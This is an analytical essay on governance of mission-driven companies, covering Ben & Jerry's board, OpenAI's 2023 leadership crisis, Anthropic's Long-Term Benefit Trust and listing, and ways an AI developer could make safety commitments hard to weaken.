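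The nine directors had authority over eleven listed social priorities, such as sustainability and support for nonprofits. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. They allocated the company's charitable giving, which by 2025 included about $5 million a year for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

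This arrangement lasted two decades without a public fight. According to the directors' own complaint in a later lawsuit against Unilever, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. If this account is accurate, the guardians protected a town from a decision the owner wanted to make. Ordinary directors seldom protected local communities in the company sales that Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita studied.

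The arrangement broke down over Avi Zinger's licence. Since the late 1980s he had made and sold the ice cream in Israel and in territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the directors told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Three months later the company removed the territories from Zinger's licence, but he went on selling there because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of their location. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a line promising to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not wanted that line and sent a separate statement to NBC.

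Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and an activist investor intervened. The directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the group lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, although renewing his licence required Ben & Jerry's consent. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. That December Ben & Jerry's removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and set term limits for directors.

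Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They also say the directors strayed from their job. The sale agreement allowed the social mission to evolve only in ways consistent with its history, and the charter described the mission as nonpartisan. The directors maintained that the decision fell within their authority over the mission.

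The harm to investors is hard to measure, since a global conglomerate's share price can fall for many reasons during a dispute that lasts years. The harm to the mission is clearer, though it was more a loss of control than a change in what customers could buy. Zinger was already selling in the territories before 2021, but under a licence that the directors could hope to end. Unilever then bypassed the directors, which left them with no licence to withhold. A critic who thinks guardians have too little power could therefore cite the same case, since the nine directors could not stop Unilever even though it could not remove them.

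### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive and takes him back

Ben & Jerry's negotiated for its mission guardians, whereas OpenAI had them because it began as a nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled a for-profit subsidiary in which investors bought equity. Their task was to ensure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, even if that lost investors money.

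In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal power to do so, and no investor could vote them out. But about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the directors running a company of about 70 people. The directors gave way, Altman regained his job and board seat, and all but one of the original directors left. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety, later started competing companies.

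Fried and Reiter think this episode, too, was bad for both investors and safety. Investors nearly lost everything, and OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". The near loss is easy to accept, because a developer that loses nine-tenths of its staff has little left to sell. The claim about safety is more speculative, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the old board had kept Altman and stayed in office. The directors' motives also matter. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted "apparently in part" for safety reasons. If other complaints about Altman weighed more, the episode is better evidence about a badly handled dismissal than about what happens when guardians put a mission first.

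In a 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of the corporation and can veto major transactions. Its Safety and Security Committee can block any of the corporation's actions that relate to safety or security. The corporation's directors must ignore investors' interests when deciding safety and security matters, and may put the mission ahead of profit on other matters.

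Fried and Reiter conclude that the reorganisation did little to reduce the danger to investors, who still cannot dismiss the guardians. They think OpenAI would have gone further if Delaware and California, which regulate it as a former pure nonprofit, had not made that difficult. The new arrangement may also worry people who want strong guardians, because the Foundation has put all but one of its directors on the corporation's board. Largely the same people therefore run the company and decide whether to block it. They would be well informed about any decision they considered blocking, but they would probably have helped to make it.

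### Anthropic's Trust before the listing

When it closed a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create a class of stock that only its Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They are meant to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

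The Class T stock gives the trustees power over board seats. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. They would also receive advance notice of certain major actions, giving the directors they elected a chance to oppose those actions.

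*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor loops, lists who held the board's seven seats as of October 2026. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trustees were entitled to fill the other four seats and had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to three of them.

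The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving the Trust without the majority it had a right to. If the Trust's three directors voted against the other three, the chief executive could normally break the tie. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by appointing somebody.

A large enough majority of stockholders could also end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed, a power that Fried and Reiter call a kill switch and Anthropic calls a failsafe. But loops found no such power in Anthropic's charter, which required the Trust's own consent to convert its stock into ordinary shares. The power therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, so the public did not know how many votes it would take to end the Trust, though the trustees and the large investors may have known.

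### The founders' share

Anthropic filed its preliminary prospectus on October 26, 2026, after giving American regulators several confidential drafts. Its plan for control changed between drafts. The first left control with the Trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and a later one added a single share for the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

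| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes | None |
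| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, including elections for the directors the Trust does not choose, no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. Before the listing, preferred stockholders could choose one director. Public investors cannot elect anyone unless the founders agree. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that these investors cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote".

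Each founder who remains has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can decide. If they cannot agree, as could happen when one founder has left and the other six are evenly split, its votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. Public shareholders would then decide the matter.

The share has no fixed expiry date and ends once most of the co-founders have gone, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Anthropic will then adopt a staggered board. This is an unusual time to choose one, because Johnson and colleagues found that takeover defences were associated with lower value at older companies, and a company its founders no longer control is likely to be older.

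The staggered board will add little protection while the Trust keeps its powers, because a bidder who won every seat open to shareholders would still face a majority the Trust had chosen. Staggered terms would matter far more if Class T stock ceased to exist, a possibility Anthropic has planned for. If that happened, or if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the company's provisions on its public benefit purpose.

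The founders can elect directors, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as also allowing them to overrule the Trust together with employees. Employees would vote through their Class E shares, and their votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. These shares expire when the founders' share does. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company until then and the Trust to run it afterwards.

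Under the process set up in 2023, the board needs only to consult the Trust before it changes Anthropic's safety framework. The trustees could, however, elect directors who would refuse to weaken the framework, or remove directors who had weakened it. Their influence over Dario Amodei is also indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust's disclosed powers do not let it dismiss him, so the directors it elects would have to do it.

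Anthropic sold its stock at $83 a share, and trading began on November 19. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. The offering and a private sale of shares together raised $107.3 billion, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer.

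The investors bought their shares after Anthropic had disclosed the arrangement, so it did not change the terms of an investment they had already made. The arrangement may still have cost the founders money despite the strong demand. Investors might have paid $90 a share for the same company with ordinary voting rights, but nobody can observe that price.

### Do guardians do too little?

Most scholars of these companies worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique and trace it to several authors, who each emphasise a different source of pressure.

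*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, focuses on employees who are paid partly in shares. It calls them "superstakeholders" because they care about the share price and the company cannot operate without them. The note concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable. OpenAI employees' threat to leave in 2023 fits this argument, though loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board had treated him could also explain it.

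Roberto Tallarita wrote in 2023 that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive", because developers need so much money from investors. According to Gad Weiss, venture capitalists pay in stages, so they can ask a company to give safety a lower priority before they provide the next round. Weiss says that large technology companies that supply a start-up can apply similar pressure, as can a founder the company cannot do without. Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir write that directors appointed to serve the public usually have neither shareholders nor money behind them, which makes their influence "largely symbolic".

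Some of these pressures on Anthropic have eased. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, even before it listed, so no single investor could threaten it by withholding money. But it also has cloud computing agreements worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz's own estimate of all its computing commitments is roughly $800 billion. A trustee considering a long pause in selling a model, such as six months, would have to accept that Anthropic would lose the revenue and still owe most of these payments.

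The Trust's record so far gives this critique some support. When Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026, the directors approved the change unanimously, and at least one director in a Trust seat, Kreps, was on the board at the time. The trustees may have been too weak to object, or they may have agreed with Holden Karnofsky that the pledge was badly designed, in which case they were doing their job. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the trustees would have let the change through in either case.

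Mowshowitz complains instead that the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The directors it has chosen include the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a co-founder of Netflix. Such people know how to supervise a large company, but they may be reluctant to overrule its scientists on whether a model is dangerous.

### Or too much?

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but think the literature has overlooked the danger that they do too much. A company run for profit can pay its managers in shares, and its investors can replace managers who fail. Nobody can reward or replace guardians by results in the same way, because the goal of benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. A guardian therefore keeps his post whether he gives in to every commercial demand or risks the whole company for a cause the mission barely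 covers. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI did the latter and were "worse than useless".

Both criticisms start from the guardians' lack of incentives, and both could be true of one company. Guardians might give way on many small decisions that nobody hears about and then fight, disastrously, over one. But the remedies conflict, because people who fear that guardians will do too little want to make them harder to dismiss, and people who fear that they will do too much want the opposite. Fried and Reiter prefer a kill switch for investors' sake, but they acknowledge that it makes guardians less able to pursue the mission. They do not claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were easier to remove.

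John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, who designed the Trust as Anthropic's lawyers, defend their own design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees elect directors, who sit with the others on the board and must weigh shareholders' returns along with the public benefit. The trustees do not run the company or divide its management with the owners, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did. Because the trustees gained seats in stages, the company could see how they behaved before they controlled a majority. Anthropic also said it wanted the structure to matter at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company, which suggests that it did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business.

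This is a reasonable answer to the fear that guardians will do too much, because there was no shared authority over a trademark to dispute, and a single trustee with a cause would first have to persuade the other trustees and then the directors. It is less reassuring about guardians doing too little. Trustees with no shares have no financial reason to favour profit, but the directors they elect still depend on managers for information and on employees to do the work. OpenAI's guardians lost because their staff could leave, and no rule about trustees' finances would have prevented that loss.

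### What the listing changed

Fried and Reiter finished their paper on May 3, 2026, almost six months before Anthropic published its prospectus. Their accounts of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI still stand, but their account of Anthropic needs revising. They argued that fear of dismissal would deter Anthropic's guardians from going too far, and that if it did not, "investors can dump them".

Public investors can no longer count on that. If the founders' share counts in a vote to end the Trust, everyone else together has 49.9 percent, too little for a simple majority, let alone a large one. If Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, so investors who think the trustees are wasting their money must persuade the founders to act.

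The founders have mixed motives. At the end of September, the seven founders held about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, counting some options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 9 percent of Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion. If a delay for safety's sake reduced that value by $100 billion, the founders would lose about $9 billion, the other shareholders about $91 billion, and the trustees nothing.

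Fried and Reiter write that Cohen and Greenfield were in the same position before they sold Ben & Jerry's. Because they were large shareholders, Cohen and Greenfield had reason to spend profits on a cause only when it meant more to them than their own share of the cost. Anthropic's founders would therefore be more careful with investors' money than a trustee with no shares, but less careful than the investors themselves. They may also favor profit when the trustees would not, because they have $9 billion at stake.

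The change matters most if the Trust ever tries to remove a chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did. Suppose the Trust's majority on the board voted to dismiss Dario Amodei because he wanted to release a model that they considered dangerous. On Mowshowitz's reading, the power to overrule the Trust would belong to Amodei himself, his sister, their five co-founders and the company's employees. Anthropic's employees could help defeat the Trust by voting, without threatening to resign as OpenAI's staff had to do to bring Altman back. This makes a sudden collapse like OpenAI's less likely, but it also makes the trustees less likely to remove a chief executive when they should.

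Fried and Reiter classed Anthropic's guardians as "partly insulated", meaning investors could still remove them. After the listing, the trustees are better protected from public shareholders but remain exposed to the people they supervise. Those people will eventually leave. If the Trust then runs the company, as Mowshowitz expects, and no one else gains the power to overrule it, Anthropic will move closer to the arrangement Fried and Reiter warn investors about.

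They also predicted that few companies would deliberately install guardians whom nobody could dismiss. Anthropic's listing is consistent with that, because it kept a way to overrule the Trust. But the prediction assumed that investors would insist on a power to overrule the guardians and hold it themselves. Anthropic's investors were willing to buy the shares while the founders held that power.

### How little three companies can prove

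Fried and Reiter report that guardians endangered or harmed investors, and defeated their own purpose, at two of the three companies. Even if the three were a random sample of all companies that might adopt guardians, we could infer very little from them about how often the arrangement fails. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, two failures in three are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

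The three companies are also not a random sample. Only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose the arrangement, because OpenAI inherited its guardians from its time as a pure nonprofit. Ben & Jerry's sold ice cream as a subsidiary of a single owner, Unilever, and its guardians clashed with Unilever over a territorial dispute. An AI developer's guardians would more likely disagree with investors about whether a model is safe to release, which is the subject they were appointed to judge. Anthropic has had its Trust since 2023, and the Trust has had the right to appoint a majority of the board for less time than that, so it has had few chances to fail.

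The count also depends on what outsiders can see. A boycott or a dismissed chief executive makes the news, but a plan that managers withdraw because the guardians would object does not. The public knows about the Waterbury plant only because the directors later sued Unilever and described it in their complaint. There may have been other such cases during the twenty quiet years, or none. A fair assessment would weigh the decisions that guardians improved against the ones they ruined, but for all three companies most of the improved decisions are missing from the public record.

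## Which arguments carry over to safety commitments

Three companies are too few to show whether a company can usefully bind itself to a safety rule. The long dispute over takeover defences provides more evidence, but most of it concerns boards that protect their own seats. Arguments against that kind of protection may not apply to a company that has promised to test its models before releasing them.

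Suppose an AI developer adopts a rule against releasing a new model until an outside laboratory has checked whether the model helps people make biological weapons. The developer could make this rule hard to drop in several ways, and the arguments about board entrenchment apply differently to each.

### The rule, the way to change it, and the people who interpret it

Legal scholars have had a similar dispute about whether a legislature may bind later legislatures. American constitutional law does not allow this. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts should abandon this principle because nobody has found a good reason for it. They divide an entrenching law into two parts, P and R. P is an ordinary rule, such as a ban on bicycles in the park. R governs how a later legislature may repeal P, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote in both houses.

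Here, P is the testing rule, and R might require six of the developer's seven directors to approve any change to P. Without R, the testing rule lasts only until a majority of the board votes against it. But a bare majority could still repeal R first and P afterwards. Posner and Vermeule close this loophole by making R apply to itself as well as to P.

Evasion is harder to prevent. A developer could call a release a "research preview", just as a legislature that cannot lift the bicycle ban could close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. This does not trouble Posner and Vermeule, because courts and legislatures routinely judge whether someone has followed a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Their answer is less reassuring inside a company whose own executives decide what the rule means. Stelling and colleagues found that executives typically have the final say under developers'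 safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including which remaining risks to accept.

A company may therefore also want to protect whoever interprets the rule, perhaps by appointing a safety officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. Posner and Vermeule leave the protection of officials out of their theory. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, use "entrenchment" for the ways that incumbents insulate both "themselves and their favored policies". A company needs to distinguish protecting people from protecting policies, because critics of takeover defences have objected mainly to people being hard to remove.

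The table shows how five arguments about protected managers apply to each kind of protection. Studies of takeover defences did not test safety rules, so these conclusions are inferences.

| Argument | Protecting a rule outright | Protecting the procedure for weakening it | Protecting the people who interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection lowers firm value | Weakens: prices omit most harm to outsiders | Weakens for the same reason | Weakens, but interpreters can also waste money |
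| Protected managers serve themselves | Fails, unless the rule shields a job | Fails, unless the procedure shields a job | Holds |
| The company loses flexibility | Holds | Weakens if good changes can still pass | Weakens, because people can adapt |
| Investors never agreed | Holds if the rule came after they bought | Holds if the procedure came after they bought | Holds more strongly, because investors cannot foresee the decisions |
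| Others rely on the promise | Holds for those who can act on it | Holds if they can see the procedure | Weakens, because judgments change |

### Share prices and self-serving managers

Bebchuk and colleagues found that each extra takeover defence was associated with a lower Tobin's Q, which critics take as a sign of waste. A safety rule could lower Q without being wasteful, because shareholders bear its cost while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a testing rule stops a developer from releasing a model early. Early release would earn the developer $50 million but carry a 10 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm to other people, which is an expected harm of $200 million. If the company expects to pay for only 5 percent of any harm, its expected bill is $10 million, so the rule costs its shareholders $40 million. It also spares everyone else an expected $190 million. The share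 price would fall even though society was, in expectation, $150 million better off.

Strine (2025) argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that companies often avoid paying for most of the harm they cause. He rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has satisfied every legitimate claim. Citing products such as tobacco, asbestos and leaded gasoline, he argues that shareholders often recover all their capital and more from companies that never fully compensate society.

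A lower share price is therefore poor evidence against a safety rule, and it is not evidence for one either, because a pointless rule would also lower the price. Still, a developer whose shares fall will find it harder to raise money and to keep employees it pays in shares. The E-index studies do not show how large these effects would be, because the index counts no promises to outsiders and the samples leave out dual-class companies.

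The argument about self-serving managers depends on what the managers gain. A staggered board makes directors' seats safer, whereas the testing rule restricts directors without giving them any extra security. The argument would apply to a safety rule that happened to protect the directors who wrote it. For example, the developer might forbid a merger with any company whose safety practices its present directors had not approved. That would look like a safety rule but work as a takeover defence, much as Quickturn's limit on its future boards protected its current one.

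Protecting the interpreters brings the agency problem back. Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals", since nobody can reward or replace them based on their results. A narrower task should reduce this problem, though Fried and Reiter do not say so. Outsiders can check whether a safety officer withheld approval until the laboratory had reported, but not whether she has benefited humanity. But an officer with such a narrow task could do nothing about a danger that the rule's drafters had not foreseen.

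### When flexibility is worth more than commitment

The argument about flexibility applies fully to safety rules, and Holden Karnofsky made it against Anthropic's pause pledge. It may be even stronger here than for takeover defences, because AI models and the tests for them change much faster than board election procedures.

A simple calculation shows when the case for binding should prevail. The figures are invented and cover one year. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the board will come under pressure to drop a rule that is still sound. An unbound board would yield with a probability of 0.8 and a bound board with 0.2, so binding lowers the chance of yielding by 0.6. If dropping the rule would cause $100 million of harm, binding is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $12 million.

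Binding can also preserve bad rules. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the rule is obsolete, perhaps because the laboratory's test no longer detects the danger. An unbound board would fix an obsolete rule with probability 0.9 and a bound board with probability 0.4, so binding lowers the chance of a fix by 0.5. If keeping the obsolete rule costs 20 a year, the expected cost of binding is 0.5 × 0.5 × 20, or 5. The benefit of binding exceeds this cost by 7.

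If keeping the obsolete rule costs 60 a year, the expected cost of binding rises to 15, which exceeds the benefit of 12 by 3. The expected cost equals the benefit when keeping the rule costs 48 a year. But a better procedure could make binding worthwhile even at 60. If it lowered the chance of fixing an obsolete rule by only 0.1, the expected cost would fall to 3.

The harm is the hardest of these figures to estimate. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, in which case 100 may be far too low. Nobody can undo a pandemic, but a company can end the burden of an obsolete rule by eventually repealing it. Yet supporters could justify almost any rule this way by assuming a large enough harm, so they also need some evidence that the rule prevents it.

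The calculation also treats yielding to pressure and fixing a rule as separate events, but in practice both are votes to change the rule. Directors who yield will probably call the rule obsolete, and directors who fix it may be accused of yielding.

### Telling a repair from a retreat

Stelling and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared successive versions of two developers' frameworks. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards. By August, xAI had dropped that commitment and said only that it might give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so.

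Google DeepMind made comparable changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 defined one danger threshold as AI research speeding up substantially from its 2020–2024 rate, for example by doubling. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function", and lets the company justify a release by arguing that the release adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

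Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they are careful about what they infer from this. A company may have learned that its earlier commitments were badly designed, or may have strengthened its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether either happened. The texts still give some evidence that a commitment has weakened, since a promise to notify the police is stronger than a statement that the company may notify them, whatever the reason for the change.

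Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy seems to improve it in one way and weaken it in another. It added regular published reports on overall risk, which plausibly helped because the policy's danger thresholds had proved hard to measure. It also dropped the general pledge to pause, which allowed Anthropic to continue in situations where the old rule would have stopped it. That weakened the commitment even if Karnofsky is right that the pledge was a mistake. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length. The explanation helps outsiders judge the decision, but it doesn't make the commitment any stronger.

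One way to identify a weakening is to ask whether the new text permits a release that the old text would have prevented. This is easier to answer than whether the board had good motives, but it also counts some improvements as weakenings. If the laboratory develops a more accurate test, which clears harmless models that the old one wrongly failed, adopting it would permit releases that the old rule prevented without making the public less safe. A procedure for weakening a rule must therefore allow some changes.

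### Binding people who never agreed

Investors who bought shares before an AI developer adopted a rule requiring it to test its models can object to the rule as they would to any other change made after they invested. But the people an untested model might harm never agreed to bear that risk. This weakens the investors' objection, although it does not show who should decide on the public's behalf.

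Later directors did not agree to the rule either, and the debate about legislatures is most helpful on this point. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013), a post on a blog about congressional law, quotes a 1995 argument by John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport that a measure preventing a later legislature from acting works as a constitutional restraint. The US Constitution has its own amendment procedure, so a legislature cannot create such a restraint by passing an ordinary law.

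Posner and Vermeule point out that ordinary laws already remain in force until someone repeals them. This is a compromise between stability and flexibility, and Congress sometimes chooses more flexibility by giving a law an expiry date. Posner and Vermeule think Congress should also be able to choose more stability. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied to their essay in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*.

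Applied to a company, McGinnis and Rappaport's argument mainly concerns which document should contain the rule. If a board passed a resolution to bind later boards, it would in effect amend the charter without the shareholders' vote. But a company can amend its charter far more easily than a country can amend its constitution. If the developer's board and shareholders both approve the testing rule as a charter provision, they have used the company's own procedure for adopting lasting restraints.

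Some procedures make a change harder without forbidding it. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) describes hypothetical rules that would obstruct a bill to move the nation's capital by limiting when members may introduce it, requiring hearings, or requiring larger majorities at certain stages. No opponent of entrenchment would object to all of these rules, though some would object to some of them. A company that requires notice and a hearing before it weakens a safety rule is therefore less open to objection than one that tries to forbid the change.

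Organisations also bind their successors without a formal rule, by making a decision hard to reverse. This is functional entrenchment, and Levinson and Sachs call the case for policing only formal entrenchment "uneasy". Posner and Vermeule give the example of a government that wants to convince its adversaries that it will stay strong. It could require a two-thirds vote to cut the military budget, or it could station troops abroad, where withdrawing them would be politically difficult. A later majority might prefer the voting rule to the deployment.

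AI developers bind their later boards when they sign long contracts for computing power. Anthropic's long cloud agreements constrain its future directors far more than its pause pledge did. Anyone who objects to a testing rule because it limits future boards should explain why these contracts are acceptable. One possible answer is that the company gets computing power in return, while the benefits of a testing rule go mostly to other people.

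### Who relies on a safety promise

The argument from reliance applies best to people who can act on a promise. A safety researcher may turn down another job to join the developer, and a rival may test its own models if it expects the developer to keep testing. Posner and Vermeule make the same argument about government debt, where a lender may accept a lower interest rate if a later government would need a supermajority to repudiate the loan.

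The public mostly does not rely on safety promises in this sense. Few people would change their plans because a company had published a testing rule, but the rule protects them even if they have never heard of it. The case for binding the company to protect them therefore depends on the harm this prevents.

Legislators may decide that a law is unnecessary because companies have already made a promise. Bebchuk and Tallarita feared that companies' promises to stakeholders would have this effect. It makes a commitment that only looks binding worse than an openly weak one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices, describes a commitment that ended without outsiders noticing. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, gave up that status without publicity in May 2024, and was still claiming it in court a year later. During that year,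 outsiders could have been relying on legal duties that xAI no longer had.

### Rivals that have made no promise

Even a reliable promise may achieve little if competitors do what the bound company refuses to do. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two AI companies are unlikely to bring much social benefit, because "unguarded" companies will rush to pursue the profitable opportunities that the others abandon. They add that rivals have been catching up with OpenAI and may have overtaken it, which reduces the public benefit of slowing its work. Key engineers could also take an abandoned project to another company or start their own.

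In the earlier calculation, binding had a benefit of 12, from the harm it prevented, and a drawback of 5. If there is a 0.5 chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, the benefit falls to 6 and binding is still narrowly worthwhile. If the chance is 0.75, the benefit falls to 3 and binding is no longer worthwhile. The break-even chance is about 0.58.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of harm. If a terrorist needs only one model that can help him, and a rival has already released an equally capable one, the developer's restraint protects hardly anyone. Accidents are different because each careless developer adds its own risk. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is 19 percent, and it falls to 10 percent if one developer eliminates its risk. Restraint by one company therefore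 removes nearly half the risk even if its rival changes nothing. The reduction would be smaller if customers moved to the rival and increased the risk there.

Several developers have responded to competition by making their own standards depend on what others do. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat. They warn that if one developer lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is concerned instead that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

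A bound developer could allow for this without leaving the decision to its own board. For example, its testing rule could lapse only when an outside body confirms that a rival has released an equally capable model without the test. A similar condition would have kept Anthropic's pause pledge in force until the situation the company feared arose, though it might have fallen behind its rivals while it waited.

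### Four ways to bind a safety rule

A company has several ways to protect the procedure for weakening a rule. The comparison below is an inference from arguments about boards and legislatures, because nobody has tested these designs against one another at AI companies.

| Design | Can it stop a unanimous board? | Does it hinder good repairs? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher vote for weakening only | No | Somewhat | Someone must decide what counts as weakening |
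| Delay with public notice | No | Only if the repair is urgent | Outsiders can object but cannot stop the change |
| Outside consent | Yes | Depends on the outsiders | It brings the agency problem back |
| Sunset clause | Only if paired with outside consent, and only until it expires | Less as the date approaches | Pressure can wait for the date |

A company could let a bare majority of directors tighten a safety rule but require a larger majority, say six of seven, to relax it. Investors already use such voting requirements. Fried and Reiter report that, under Anthropic's charter before its listing, certain board decisions might need either the approval of a director chosen by preferred investors or the votes of at least 61 percent of the directors, which means five on a board of seven. A higher threshold can protect a safety rule only if the board is divided. Anthropic's directors approved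 version 3.0 unanimously, so no voting threshold would have preserved the pause pledge.

With delay and public notice, the board publishes a proposed change and its reasons, then waits before adopting it, so employees, customers and officials have time to object. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges AI developers' voluntary commitments by whether outsiders can see what the company does, require it to justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Rost finds that voluntary commitments fail all three tests, and that no outside body could do any of these things when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025. These ratings are one person's judgment. Public notice would let outsiders see more and give them a chance to argue, but it would not let them impose consequences.

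Delay does little harm when a repair can wait. Suppose a ninety-day notice period lowers the chance of yielding to pressure by 0.3, half as much as in the earlier calculation, so it is worth 6. It also makes the company keep an obsolete rule for an extra quarter of a year. If an obsolete rule causes a loss of 20 a year, and the chance that the rule is obsolete is 0.5, the expected loss from the delay is 2.5. If the yearly loss is 60, the expected loss is 7.5, which is more than the notice period is worth. An emergency exception would reduce this loss, but a board under commercial pressure might declare an emergency to avoid the notice period.

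Outside consent is the only one of the four that can stop a unanimous board by itself. It also creates guardians, who Fried and Reiter warn may do too little or too much. If these guardians could decide only whether to relax one named rule, their power would be narrower than that of the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI. They would still need their own technical advice, since they would find it hard to disagree with the company if they depended on its account of a model.

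A sunset clause limits how long an obsolete rule can last, but people stop relying on a protection before it expires. Expiry can also cause conflict. Posner and Vermeule quote James Madison's warning that if laws lapsed regularly, "the most violent struggles" would follow between those who wanted to revive them and those who wanted to change them.

Posner and Vermeule's distinction between a rule and the special procedure for changing it suggests a better version of the sunset clause, in which only the procedure expires. After five years, the developer would still have to test its models, but a simple majority of directors could change that requirement. If everyone forgot the date, the testing rule would continue to protect the public, whereas under an ordinary sunset clause it would lapse unless someone acted to save it.

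These designs work better together. Public notice is a small burden for most rules, and outside consent is easier to justify for the few that guard against irreversible harm. A company could let the consent requirement expire after a few years so that a mistaken veto would not last indefinitely.

### A safety committee, or a regulator

All four designs depend on a company choosing to bind itself. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) instead propose that state corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would be modeled on those that public companies use for audits, executive pay and board nominations. It would track the risks and benefits of AI with help from inside and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, and require periodic audits.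 Fan and Nguyen concede that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but consider safety important enough to justify it.

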